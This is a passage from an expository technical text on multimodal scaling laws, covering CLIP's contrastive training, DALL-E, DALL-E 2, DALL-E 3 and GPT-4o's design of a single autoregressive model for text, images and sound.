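The same form of scaling law also fits video models that use diffusion, the training goal behind Sora. In *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fitted it to models with 17 to 260 million parameters and found exponents of 0.32 for model size and 0.29 for data. They then tested the law on two larger models, one with 1.07 billion parameters and the other with 720 million but far more training data. The predicted losses were off by 0.03% and 0.15%, respectively.

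Yin and colleagues found that the best model size grew with training compute C as C^0.41, whereas Henighan and colleagues had found an exponent of 0.71 for their next-token video models. Video diffusion models are sensitive to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, and to the batch size, the amount of data behind each update. When Yin and colleagues kept both settings fixed instead of tuning them, their estimates of the best model size were too large. At 10²² operations, tuning the settings led to a model 40% smaller with about the same loss.

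So loss is predictable for video diffusion too, at least for small models and low resolutions, but it means less than it does for text. A diffusion loss is a squared error rather than a surprise in nats, and even a perfect model could not recover the added noise exactly, because many clean clips are compatible with the same noisy one. The loss floor of 0.49 is therefore not an entropy in the sense used for text. Yin and colleagues relied on loss alone because they had no standard measure of video quality.

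### Can one network beat two?

These scaling laws all describe models of one kind of data, or of images with their captions. Sutskever's compression argument suggests that learning two kinds together should not make a model worse at predicting either. But a real network has a limited number of parameters to share between them, so it may predict both less well than separate networks would.

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, measured this in more than 250 training runs at Meta. They turned everything into tokens and used seven kinds of data: text, images, captioned images, speech, transcribed speech, computer code, and molecules written as strings. After fitting a law to each, they trained models on seven pairs, half the tokens from each member, and fitted

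L(N, Dᵢ, Dⱼ) = ½[L(N, Dᵢ) + L(N, Dⱼ)] − Cᵢⱼ + Aᵢⱼ/N^α + Bᵢⱼ/(Dᵢ + Dⱼ)^β

The first term is the average loss of two separate models, each with N parameters. Cᵢⱼ is the most that training on both kinds of data together could reduce the loss, and corresponds to the shared structure in the compression argument. The last two terms are the loss added by competition between the two kinds of data, which shrinks as the model and the data grow. Each pair has its own α and β.

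When the model is small, the penalties from combining two kinds of data exceed the benefit, Cᵢⱼ, and two separate networks do better. Aghajanyan and colleagues call the point at which the penalties equal the benefit the competition barrier. For untranscribed speech combined with text, their scaling law predicted that crossing the barrier with the least compute would take a model with 28 billion parameters trained on 45 billion tokens. They trained one with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, and it crossed the barrier.

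The prediction was made before the run, for a model well above the 6.7 billion parameters of the largest models used for the fit. The result also shows that training on two kinds of data together can improve prediction without matched pairs, as Sutskever's argument implies. But this is only one test, on one combination of data types. The comparison also averages over speech and text, so it doesn't show that the joint model improved on both.

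In these runs, the overall loss fell smoothly even when the model stopped improving on one modality for a time while improving on the other, as sometimes happened. A model with 2.7 billion parameters made no progress on speech for about 15,000 steps. Such stalls were rarer in larger models.

### Joining early or late

Until recently, most models that accept images combined a vision encoder, trained first, with a language model that processes its output. To find out whether this design is inherently better, Shukor and colleagues at Apple and the Sorbonne trained 457 models on text, captioned images, and web pages that mix text and images. In the "early fusion" models, image patches went almost directly into a single transformer, while in the "late fusion" models they first passed through a separate vision encoder. Both designs started from random parameters.

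The two designs scaled almost identically. Loss fell as C^−0.049 in both, close to the exponent of −0.048 that OpenAI had found for GPT-3 on text alone. Early fusion was slightly better in small models, used less memory, trained faster, and reached its best loss with fewer parameters. These results are a good argument for the simpler design, but they give only limited support for learning from all kinds of data together. The models produced only text, so their loss measured how well images helped them predict words, and they never had to predict an image.

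Shukor and colleagues got a larger gain from a mixture of experts. In this design, part of each layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and a learned router sends each token to only a few of them, so the model can have many more parameters without using them all on every token. The experts specialised in text or images without being assigned to either, and the learned router did better than a fixed rule that assigned tokens by modality.

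### Models that also predict images

In *Beyond Language Modeling*, a study from Meta and New York University, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict both text and images. They used Transfusion, a method in which one transformer learns text by next-token prediction and images by diffusion. They mainly compared a model trained on 520 billion tokens of text with models trained on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of visual data.

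The model trained on text and uncaptioned video had slightly lower perplexity on ordinary web text than the model trained on text alone. Adding captioned images gave the worst perplexity of the mixtures tested. The researchers suspect this is because captions are worded differently from normal web text, and they found that the kinds of captions least like normal text worsened results the most. Every mixture did slightly worse than text alone on a collection of notes unlike the training data.

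Adding text to a fixed amount of visual data lowered the diffusion loss and made generated images match their prompts better. At a budget of 10²¹ operations, a joint model trained on both slightly outperformed models trained on only one. Its perplexity was 13.3, against 13.6 for the text-only model, and its FID, a measure of image error, was 39.3, against 41.5 for the vision-only model (lower is better for both measures). When the models used mixtures of experts, the text-only model had slightly lower perplexity than the joint model, at 12.0 against 12.3.

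The models were only partly a single network, however, because by default each layer processed text and image tokens in separate sub-networks that shared only the attention. They also received images through SigLIP 2, a vision encoder that other researchers had already trained on captioned images, so some of the compatibility between vision and language may have come from that training. It can't be the whole explanation, because models that took raw pixels as input did at least as well on text, although they generated worse images.

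A later study from Meta, *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), separates language, image understanding and image generation. When the researchers held the visual data at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text, every measure of image understanding and generation improved. The diffusion loss fell even for images generated without a prompt, so the gain did not come only from better reading of prompts. Adding data for image understanding improved generation but slightly lowered language scores, while adding data for generation had little effect on language or image understanding.

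The same study found that models did better when they were trained on images from the start than when images were added after they had learned language. Models trained on images late relied more on what they had learned from text and made less use of the picture. This does not contradict Shukor and colleagues, because the Meta team changed the stage of training at which images were introduced, while Shukor and colleagues changed the part of the network where text and images are combined.

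### The newest measurements disagree

Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, give the least favourable picture for training everything together. In 268 runs they trained mixtures of experts, with up to 8.3 billion parameters, on text, images and sound. Everything was next-token prediction, which makes this the closest of these studies to the idea of predicting everything as one sequence. They kept the Chinchilla form but replaced the number of parameters and the amount of data with effective values. Without repeated data, these are

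effective parameters for modality m = N × exp[cₘ(1 − hₘ)]

effective data for modality m = Dₘ × exp[Σₖ vₖ→ₘ hₖ]

where hₘ is the share of the training tokens that belong to m, and the sum runs over the other modalities. The coefficient cₘ measures how much m suffers from sharing the network. The coefficient vₖ→ₘ measures whether data of kind k help (positive) or interfere (negative).

Images and text interfered with each other about equally, with coefficients of −0.56 for images on text and −0.58 for text on images. Adding 100 billion image tokens to a trillion text tokens raises the text loss as much as removing about 51 billion text tokens would, and text also loses the use of about 4% of the parameters. Images interfered most with sound (−0.80), while sound had no reliable effect on images or text. A modality that makes up a tenth of the data keeps the effective use of 66% of the parameters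 if it is text, 47% if it is images, and 19% if it is sound.

When the team separated the two tasks they had combined as "vision", they found that text helped the models predict captions from images (+0.40) but made them worse at predicting images from captions (−0.72).

On three runs that were not used to fit the law, eight of its nine predictions were within 2.6% of the measured loss. The exception was text loss in a run where a text model was trained further, mainly on images and sound. So the coefficients describe these models well, but it is unclear how far they apply to others.

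The results of Khandelwal and colleagues may conflict less with the Meta studies than they appear to. Khandelwal and colleagues used captioned images and no video, and Tong and colleagues also found that captioned images hurt language. The studies do disagree about whether text helps image generation. The Meta models learned images by diffusion on features from a pretrained encoder, whereas the models of Khandelwal and colleagues learned to predict codes from a tokenizer. That difference is probably not the full explanation, because *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* reports that modalities helped each other with several kinds of visual tokens. A direct comparison would have to change one of these choices at a time.

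The studies also disagree about how to divide computing between model size and data.

| Study | Loss measured on | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henighan and colleagues | All modalities, next token | about 0.7 | about 0.3 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues (Chinchilla) | Text | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Yin and colleagues | Video, diffusion | 0.41 | about 0.59 |
| Shukor and colleagues, early fusion | Text, with and without images | 0.53 | 0.47 |
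| Tong and colleagues, without experts | Text | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Tong and colleagues, without experts | Images, diffusion | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Text | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Images, next token | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Sound, next token | 0.62 | 0.38 |

For text, studies since Chinchilla have found that extra compute should be split roughly evenly between a larger model and more data. For images and video, both diffusion studies found that data should grow faster than the model. Tong and colleagues calculate that a single network trained on both text and visual data would need a ratio of visual data to text 14 times higher at 100 billion parameters than at 1 billion, and 51 times higher at a trillion. Engineers would therefore have to train such a model on too little visual data or too much text. Using a mixture of experts halved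 the gap between the scaling exponents for text and vision, from 0.10 to 0.05. Khandelwal and colleagues found no such gap when they used next-token prediction for images, so diffusion may cause it rather than visual data itself.

If vision does need that much data, repeating images will not supply it. In the fit by Khandelwal and colleagues, a second pass through the same images was worth 63% of a pass through new ones, a third 23% and a fifth 3%. All passes combined can't be worth more than about two passes through new images, however many the model makes. For sound, the limit is about 2.8. Repeated data may lose value especially fast for mixtures of experts, since other researchers have found that they overfit repeated text faster than ordinary models do.

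### What only matched pairs can teach

Speech and text helped each other in Aghajanyan and colleagues' largest model without being matched. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, show where that kind of help runs out. They divide what two modalities convey about an answer into four parts:

total information = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

R is the information that either modality conveys alone, U₁ is what only the first conveys, U₂ is what only the second conveys, and S, the synergy, is what only the two together convey.

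In their clearest experiment, a network received pictures and recordings of four digits and had to give a four-digit answer. The first digit of the answer appeared only in the picture, the second only in the recording, and the third in both. The fourth was the last digit of the sum of a pictured digit and a spoken one, so neither source alone gave any information about it. The researchers held the amount of each kind of data fixed and varied how much of it came in matched pairs.

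Unmatched data lowered the loss on the first three digits but never on the fourth. Matched data began to lower the loss on the fourth digit only once the network had about 2,900 different pairs and about 40,000 exposures to them, counting repeats. When the network saw all the pairs first and unmatched data afterwards, it learned the fourth digit and then forgot it. There was a similar threshold, at a median of about 2,600 pairs, in a test with real photographs where a model judged whether a sentence about two pictures was true.

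These experiments used small classifiers, so their thresholds will not carry over to the pretraining of a large generative model, where the thresholds may well be higher. In the digit experiment, the network needed more pairs when synergy made up a smaller part of the total loss, and synergy is probably a very small part of the loss in ordinary pretraining. The total loss could then fall smoothly for a long time, as the scaling laws predict, while the model learned nothing that requires combining visual input with audio or text.

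## What did CLIP and DALL-E do, and how much of it was sequence prediction?

The web has many captioned images, each a matched pair of image and text. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI released two systems trained on such pairs, CLIP and DALL-E, on the same day in January 2021.

### CLIP's training goal

Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). To cover many subjects, they searched for captions containing any of 500,000 terms, drawn largely from English Wikipedia, and kept at most 20,000 pairs for each term.

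CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder with the contrastive loss described earlier. The similarity of an image and a caption is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The table shows the loss for an invented batch of three image-caption pairs, with τ = 0.07, its value at the start of CLIP's training.

| | "red ball on grass" | "a sleeping dog" | "boats at dusk" | Probability of the right caption |
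|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a ball | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.84 |
| Photo of a dog on a lawn | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Photo of a harbour | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| Probability of the right photo | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.94 | |

Dividing the dog photo's three similarities by 0.07 gives 3, 3 and 0. Their exponentials are 20.1, 20.1 and 1, so the right caption gets a probability of 20.1 ÷ 41.2, or 0.49, and a loss of 0.72. The average loss over the three photos is 0.33. The same calculation down the columns, which picks a photo for each caption, gives 0.27. CLIP's loss is the mean of the two, 0.30. Giving all three options equal probability would produce a loss of ln 3, or 1.10. Most of the loss comes from the dog photo, so training would mainly push its vector away from "red ball on grass" and towards its own caption.

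CLIP's real batches had 32,768 pairs, for which random guessing gives a loss of 10.4. Even at that size, the loss rewards only information that separates a pair from the others in its batch. Detecting a dog is usually enough to match the dog photo to its caption. The direction the dog faces matters only if another caption in the batch differs in little besides that direction, which is rare in a random batch.

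### Turning a caption into a classifier

To classify images with CLIP, a user writes a caption for each possible answer, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". CLIP chooses the caption whose vector is most similar to the image's. The caption vectors serve as the weights of a linear classifier. The text encoder produces these weights from words alone, whereas a linear probe learns its weights from labelled examples.

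CLIP's accuracy depends on how the labels are worded. ImageNet has one category for the bird called a crane and another for the machine, and the word alone does not distinguish them. Putting each label into "A photo of a …" raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the vectors of 80 different phrasings added another 3.5. The results also depend on which labels are available. OpenAI's post *CLIP* describes a test in which researchers offered offensive labels such as "criminal" and "animal" alongside labels for race. CLIP gave the offensive labels to about 32.3% of images of people aged 20 or under, but to 8.7% once "child" was also available.

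The best CLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet without training on any of its 1.28 million labelled photographs. The original ResNet-50, a standard network, got the same score after training on all of them. An earlier zero-shot system had reached 11.5%, but CLIP probably used more than a thousand times as much computation. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that their results were not purely zero-shot, because they repeatedly checked CLIP against the test datasets while developing it.

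Networks trained on ImageNet usually do much worse on other kinds of images of the same objects. The team tested CLIP on seven collections of such images, including sketches, artistic renditions and video frames. CLIP shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy on these collections by up to 75%. The researchers then used ImageNet's labels to fit a linear classifier to CLIP's features. This raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the seven collections fell slightly. The only collection with a clear gain was built by closely copying ImageNet's procedure, so the classifier had apparently learned patterns specific to the dataset rather than more about the objects. The team could not tell whether CLIP's robustness came from avoiding ImageNet's labels or from the size and variety of its training data.

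CLIP was barely better than chance at counting objects or judging the distance to the nearest car. It was also poor at telling apart models of cars, types of aircraft and species of flowers. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it scored 88%, lower than a simple classifier working on raw pixels, because its training data contained almost nothing similar. Radford and colleagues concluded that their approach was an attempt to avoid brittle generalization, rather than solve it, by training on data so varied that most tests would resemble something in it.

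*Searching for Multimodal Intelligence*, a set of thesis slides by Tong, describes a systematic search for what CLIP misses. Tong and co-workers looked for pairs of images with almost identical CLIP vectors (a cosine above 0.95) but clearly different vectors (below 0.6) in DINOv2, a model trained on images without text. They found that CLIP often missed which way a rabbit was facing, whether there were one or two drinks, and whether a butterfly's wings were open. Training that rewards only telling captions apart would be expected to leave such gaps, since web captions seldom mention these details.

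### Why OpenAI dropped caption prediction

CLIP began as a sequence prediction project. The team first trained an image network together with a transformer that predicted captions word by word, and compared methods by how fast they learned to classify ImageNet zero-shot. The transformer used twice as much computing as the image network and learned three times more slowly than a crude baseline that predicted which words a caption contained, in any order. Replacing the baseline's objective with the contrastive one made learning another four times faster. Multiplying the two figures makes the contrastive objective twelve times faster than word-by-word prediction. In its post, OpenAI reported a 4 to 10 times advantage for the contrastive objective in small and medium experiments.

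The team's explanation was that the exact words of a caption are very hard to predict. A photo of a red ball might come with "red ball on grass" or "Max's third birthday". Information theory makes the point more precise. For a perfect captioner,

average surprise of a caption, given its image = H(caption) − I(image; caption)

where H is the entropy of captions in general and I is the mutual information. An image network can help only with I, yet much of a captioner's training goes into learning how people write. The contrastive loss concerns only the shared information. By a standard result, on average over random batches of N pairs,

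I(image; caption) ≥ ln N − contrastive loss

In the three-pair example, the right-hand side is 1.10 − 0.30, or 0.80 nats. For CLIP's batches it can't exceed 10.4 nats, however much information an image and its caption share.

OpenAI's choice of contrastive training was sensible, but judging it by zero-shot classification favoured it. Radford and colleagues point out that each step of CLIP's training resembles an image classification test with 32,768 classes, so contrastive training was the most direct preparation for that task. *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* (Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, compared contrastive training with captioning, using the same data, computing and model capacity for both. Captioning produced image encoders that were competitive at classification and better at tasks combining vision and language, and it scaled at least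 as well. The survey *Foundational Models Defining a New Era in Vision* (2023) adds that these captioners generally still trailed in zero-shot classification, though the gap shrank with scale. Caption prediction was therefore inefficient for OpenAI's purpose, but it was not a poor way to learn about images.

CLIP-type encoders remain common in open models that combine vision and language. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) names LLaVA and Molmo as examples. But the encoders' training goals have become more mixed. *OpenVision 3* (2026) describes how SigLIP 2, a successor to CLIP, added captioning and masked prediction, and *OpenVision 2* (2025) dropped the contrastive goal and found captioning alone often preferable. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) compared encoders at equal compute. A contrastive encoder scored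 highest on ImageNet, and WebSSL, an encoder trained without captions, scored lowest, but WebSSL had the best average after multimodal training. ImageNet accuracy, which OpenAI based its 2021 decision on, is therefore an unreliable guide to which encoder will work best in a multimodal model.

### DALL-E

OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021) describes the system as a 12-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that extends the findings from GPT-3 and Image GPT. The system differs from Image GPT mainly in predicting codes instead of pixels. Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) give two reasons in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*. A 256 × 256 image has 196,608 colour values, and predicting them all would take far too much memory. A model trained to predict pixels also tends to use its capacity for fine detail rather than for the larger structures that make objects recognizable.

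They therefore first trained an image tokenizer, which represents each image as a 32 × 32 grid of codes, each chosen from 8,192 options. This gives 1,024 codes per image, 192 times fewer than the number of colour values. Since 8,192 is 2¹³, each code takes 13 bits, and the codes for a whole image take 1,664 bytes.

The tokenizer is awkward to train because a network learns from the effects of small changes, and choosing a single code is all-or-nothing. The team had the encoder pass on a weighted mixture of codes at first, then gradually sharpened the mixture until it was close to a single choice. The finished tokenizer kept the main features of a picture but sometimes lost the texture of fur, the writing on a shopfront or thin lines.

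With the tokenizer fixed, the team trained the transformer on 250 million image-caption pairs from the web. Each sequence had up to 256 text tokens followed by 1,024 image codes, and the transformer learned to predict them in order, as in the red-ball example. The team adjusted the loss only by weighting it, seven eighths for the image codes and one eighth for the text, because they mainly wanted good images.

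Drawing 1,024 codes one after another is slow. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, gives 30 seconds per image on a single graphics processor as an example of how long token-by-token generation can take. For most of the published results, DALL-E generated 512 candidates per caption, and CLIP ranked them by how well they matched the text. The automatic quality scores improved clearly up to about 32 candidates and slowly after that. The pictures that impressed people in 2021 therefore depended on both a next-token predictor and a contrastive model.

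Ramesh and colleagues compared DALL-E with DF-GAN, one of the best earlier systems, on captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. DF-GAN had trained on that collection and DALL-E had not. A majority of five judges found DALL-E's image more realistic for 90% of captions and a better match to the caption for 93%. On FID, a measure of image error, DALL-E was within 2 points of the best earlier system. When the researchers slightly blurred all the images, including the real ones, DALL-E led by about 6 points, which suggests that its weakness was in the fine detail the tokenizer had discarded. About 21% of the MS-COCO test images were in DALL-E's training data, but removing them made no significant difference. On CUB, a collection of bird photographs, DALL-E's FID was nearly 40 points worse than the best earlier system's.

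DALL-E also acquired some abilities that its makers had not expected. If the top half of an image showed a cat and the caption asked for the same cat as a sketch below, it could draw a similar-looking cat. It was less reliable at matching descriptions to objects. For "a baby hedgehog in a christmas sweater walking a dog", it sometimes put sweaters on both animals.

### DALL-E 2

DALL-E 2 turned CLIP around. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, built it from two parts. A "prior" takes a caption y and produces a CLIP image vector v, and a decoder turns that vector into an image x:

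p(x | y) = p(v | y) × p(x | v, y)

The equation is exact because CLIP always maps the same image to the same vector. The decoder is a diffusion model with 3.5 billion parameters. It produces a 64 × 64 picture, which two smaller diffusion models enlarge to 1,024 × 1,024.

The team tried two versions of the prior, one using next-token prediction and one using diffusion, each with about a billion parameters. The next-token version needed a sequence, but a CLIP vector is a list of 1,024 numbers with no natural order. The team compressed the vector to 319 components, sorted them from most to least important, rounded each to one of 1,024 levels, and trained a transformer to predict them in that order. The diffusion version worked directly on the continuous vector. The team then compared both versions of DALL-E 2 with GLIDE, OpenAI's 2021 diffusion model, which used no CLIP image vectors.

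| Measure | Autoregressive prior | Diffusion prior |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred to GLIDE for realism | 47.1% | 48.9% |
| Preferred to GLIDE for matching the caption | 41.1% | 45.3% |
| Preferred to GLIDE for variety | 62.6% | 70.5% |
| FID on MS-COCO (lower is better) | 10.63 | 10.39 |
| Training examples processed by the prior | 4.1 billion | 2.5 billion |

The percentages have margins of error of about 3 points, so diffusion was clearly better only for variety, but it matched or beat the autoregressive prior on everything else with less training. The experiment is weak evidence on whether next-token prediction suits images, because it tested the prediction of a short vector that the team had to convert into a sequence, and a diffusion model drew the picture in both cases.

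Comparing DALL-E 2 with the first DALL-E gives substantial evidence that diffusion was a better way to make pictures than sequence prediction with the methods of 2022, although the two models differ in many ways. DALL-E 2's prior, decoder and enlarging models trained on the same dataset of about 250 million images as the first DALL-E and had 5.5 billion parameters in total, less than half as many. Its FID was 10.39, compared with about 28 for the first DALL-E (lower is better). Some of the difference must come from the first DALL-E's lossy tokenizer and some from the CLIP model inside DALL-E 2, which had trained on about 650 million images.

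Using CLIP vectors had drawbacks. DALL-E 2 did worse than GLIDE on the prompt "a red cube on top of a blue cube", often giving the cubes the wrong colours. It also had trouble producing legible words. Ramesh and colleagues suspected that a CLIP vector does not encode which property belongs to which object, and found that the decoder mixed up colours and objects even when it started from the CLIP vector of a real image. The contrastive goal would explain this, because "red cube on blue cube" and "blue cube on red cube" would almost never appear in the same batch. Giving the decoder the caption as well as the vector helped little.

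### DALL-E 3

OpenAI began adding DALL-E 3 to ChatGPT in October 2023, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). By then, the company had concluded that much of the remaining trouble with image generation came from the captions in the training data. Betker, Goh and colleagues point out in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* that web captions often omit backgrounds and the colours, positions and numbers of objects, and that many are wrong. In one example, the caption for a photograph of a bathtub was about a plumbing website.

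Their remedy was a captioner, a language model that predicts each word of a description from the previous words and the image's CLIP vector. They trained it first on ordinary image-caption pairs, using both word prediction and a contrastive objective, and then on a small set of long, detailed descriptions. To measure the benefit, they trained otherwise identical diffusion models on different captions for the same images, and used CLIP to score how similar each generated image was to its prompt. The model trained on 95% detailed synthetic captions scored slightly higher than the one trained on the original captions when the test prompts were original captions, and much higher when they were detailed ones.

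DALL-E 3 is a larger diffusion model trained on the same 95% mixture. It encodes prompts with T5, a text encoder from Google, instead of CLIP vectors. On DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts, GPT-4 with vision judged 70.4% of its images correct, against 49.0% for DALL-E 2. When GPT-4 first expanded the prompts into detailed descriptions, the figures were 81.0% and 52.4%. In a separate test of whether objects had the right colours, DALL-E 3 scored 81.1% and DALL-E 2 59.2%. Betker and colleagues warn that DALL-E 3 had many other improvements, so these gains do not measure the effect of captions alone. They also found that GPT-4 with vision was no better than chance at some tasks, including counting.

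The captioner was unreliable about where objects were and tended to invent species names for plants, which made DALL-E 3 unreliable in the same respects. The image model also came to depend on long prompts, so OpenAI had GPT-4 rewrite every request sent through its developer interface. According to OpenAI's *What's new with DALL·E-3?*, developers could not turn this off.

### Was it one programme?

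| Component | What it learned to do | Next-token prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Match images with captions | No |
| DALL-E's tokenizer | Rebuild images from codes | No |
| DALL-E's transformer | Predict text tokens, then image codes | Yes |
| DALL-E 2's prior | Turn a caption into a CLIP image vector | Tested, but diffusion did better |
| DALL-E 2's and 3's image generators | Remove noise | No |
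| DALL-E 3's captioner | Describe images in words | Yes, with a contrastive goal alongside |

Of OpenAI's CLIP and DALL-E systems, only the first DALL-E generated images by strict next-token prediction. It is still reasonable to treat them all as one programme. In the CLIP paper, Radford and colleagues began with the success of GPT-3 and asked whether learning from web text could bring a similar breakthrough in vision. Like the GPT models, CLIP was trained towards one general goal on a huge body of data that nobody had labelled for the purpose, then tested on tasks it had not been trained for. It also scaled similarly, with average error over 36 datasets falling along a power law as computing grew 44-fold, although results on individual datasets were much more erratic. DALL-E 2 kept the first DALL-E's data and its aim of drawing anything a caption could describe.

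The case against crediting sequence prediction is that the researchers kept changing the training goal. For CLIP, they gave up predicting captions because matching them with images took less computing. For DALL-E 2's prior, they preferred diffusion to next-token prediction because it gave better results with less computing. Sutskever's compression argument does not cover CLIP, which can discard most of an image and still match it with its caption. Web data also became less important, since OpenAI replaced most of the original captions for DALL-E 3 with model-written ones.

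These systems therefore share scale and a general goal, and their success is evidence for that broader approach rather than for next-token prediction in particular. It is not evidence against next-token prediction either. Google's Parti, described in *From paintbrush to pixel* (2023), generated images token by token in 2022, and Betker and colleagues cite it as showing that a larger model of this kind follows prompts better. OpenAI returned to the method with GPT-4o.

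## How does GPT-4o handle text, sound and images in one model?

In 2023 ChatGPT could hold a spoken conversation, describe photographs and draw by passing text between separate models. In a spoken conversation, the language model received only a transcript. If a user groaned "great, another meeting" while a colleague laughed in the background, the transcript would omit the groan and the laughter, and the language model might take the remark as good news. Even if it recognized the sarcasm, it could only output text, which the speech model would read aloud without any information about how the user sounded.

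Engineers could have made the transcriber add labels such as "groaning", but they would have had to decide in advance which features of a voice mattered. The chain was also slow, because each model could start only after the one before it had finished. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o responds to speech in 0.32 seconds on average and 0.23 seconds at best, compared with an average of 5.4 seconds for the GPT-4 chain.

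Pictures also changed when one model described them in text for another to draw. In the talk *See, Hear, Speak, Draw*, OpenAI employees Kilpatrick and Fishman (2023) had GPT-4 describe a photograph of a Halloween display and DALL-E 3 redraw it from the description. The new picture had black marble and white spiders that were not in the original. GPT-4 then compared the two pictures and rewrote the prompt. The new prompt removed the marble and made the spider black, but also made it bigger. Fishman said he wanted a single model that could reason across modalities.

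### GPT-4 with vision

GPT-4 with vision was a partial step toward one model for text, sound and images, since it accepted text and images together but wrote only text. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) listed exam scores for GPT-4 with and without vision.

| Exam | With vision | Without vision |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | 298 | 298 |
| LSAT, for law schools (120–180) | 163 | 161 |
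| SAT Math (200–800) | 700 | 690 |
| GRE Quantitative (130–170) | 163 | 157 |
| GRE Verbal (130–170) | 169 | 165 |
| AMC 12, a school mathematics contest (out of 150) | 60 | 48 |
| AMC 10, for younger pupils (out of 150) | 30 | 36 |
| US chemistry olympiad, local exam (out of 60) | 36 | 38 |

Vision made little difference to most exam scores. The version with vision scored four points higher on the verbal GRE, which has hardly any pictures, but lower on AMC 10 and chemistry, so much of the variation is probably noise. These exams are mostly text, which makes them a poor test of what a model gains from images.

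### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4o

In May 2024, OpenAI announced that it had trained GPT-4o "end-to-end across text, vision, and audio", with a single network processing all inputs and outputs. An error in a predicted sound can therefore adjust the same parameters that process words and pictures. The system card, published that August, describes the model as autoregressive and lists web pages, code, mathematics, images, audio and video as training data, with text and voice data running up to October 2023.

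OpenAI has never published GPT-4o's parameter count, its training compute, the share of each modality in its training data, or how it turns images and sound into tokens. OpenAI also published little evidence that the model uses tone of voice well. For most of the speech tests, OpenAI converted existing text questions into synthetic speech and scored only the words of the answers.

"One model" describes how OpenAI trained GPT-4o better than it describes what the company sold. The products also took longer to arrive than the announcement suggested. At launch, users could send GPT-4o text and images and get text back. Image output came more than ten months later, after Google's Gemini had it, as the programmer Willison pointed out in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*. Developers who wanted sound had to use a separate version of the model, which *OmniVox* (2025), a study of emotion recognition,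 describes as accepting audio and text but not images.

### Was a smaller model a break with scaling?

The LessWrong reader who objected that GPT-4o was smaller than GPT-4 was probably right about the size. GPT-4o ran twice as fast as GPT-4 Turbo, the previous flagship, at half the price. This doesn't prove that it had fewer parameters, since OpenAI said it had spent two years improving efficiency "at every layer of the stack". One improvement was a new text tokenizer, which cut a sample sentence from 145 tokens to 33 in Gujarati, but only from 27 to 24 in English. Combined with the price cut, this made the Gujarati sentence about a ninth as expensive to process.

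A smaller model can still be consistent with scaling. The Chinchilla results showed that engineers had been making models too large for their data, and a company that serves millions of users has a further reason to train a small model for longer. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether GPT-4o was scaled up or down in this way without knowing how much computing was used to train it. GPT-4o matched but did not beat GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code, so its release was not evidence that more scale brings more ability, or that learning from sound and images improves reasoning in text.

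### The whiteboard

The most detailed public clue to the design is a picture that GPT-4o drew. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) opens with a realistic image of a woman writing on a whiteboard, and the prompt specifies every word on it. The text begins, "Suppose we directly model p(text, pixels, sound) with one big autoregressive transformer." VentureBeat's *OpenAI president shares first image generated by GPT-4o* describes an earlier version from the week of GPT-4o's launch, in which the same proposal appears on a blackboard and ends with a question about the pros and cons. The 2025 whiteboard lists them.

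p(text, pixels, sound) is the joint probability of all three kinds of data. When a model learns it by next-token prediction, the order of the tokens determines the task. Predicting pixels after text produces a drawing, predicting text after pixels produces a caption, and predicting sound after sound produces a reply in a spoken conversation.

OpenAI lists four advantages. Image generation gains "vast world knowledge" because the parameters that learned from text also predict the image. In one example, the prompt is program code with a request to draw what it means, so the model has to work out what the code would display. The "next-level text rendering" comes from having the prompt in the same sequence as the image, so the model can attend directly to a word in the prompt while predicting the part of a street sign where it belongs. "Native in-context learning" means that users can supply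 pictures as examples, which the model uses without retraining. OpenAI demonstrated this by uploading reference images and asking for a vehicle with triangular wheels. A "unified post-training stack" lets engineers refine text, images and speech with the same methods after pretraining.

The first drawback is "varying bit-rate across modalities". One second of uncompressed speech, at 24,000 samples of 16 bits each, takes 384,000 bits. The two or three words spoken in that second take about 120 bits as plain text, roughly 3,000 times fewer. A model that predicted raw samples would use nearly all its tokens, and most of its training, on the fine detail of sound waves. The caption experiments by Henighan and colleagues showed the same problem with pixels.

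The second drawback is "compute not adaptive", meaning that a standard transformer does nearly the same amount of calculation for every token, whether it represents a patch of empty sky or the hardest letter on a sign.

OpenAI proposes two fixes. The first is to "model compressed representations", which means predicting a tokenizer's codes instead of raw pixels or samples. The second is to "compose autoregressive prior with a powerful decoder", so that the transformer determines what the picture contains and where, and a second network adds the fine detail. A diagram on the board shows tokens passing through a transformer and then a diffusion model, which outputs pixels.

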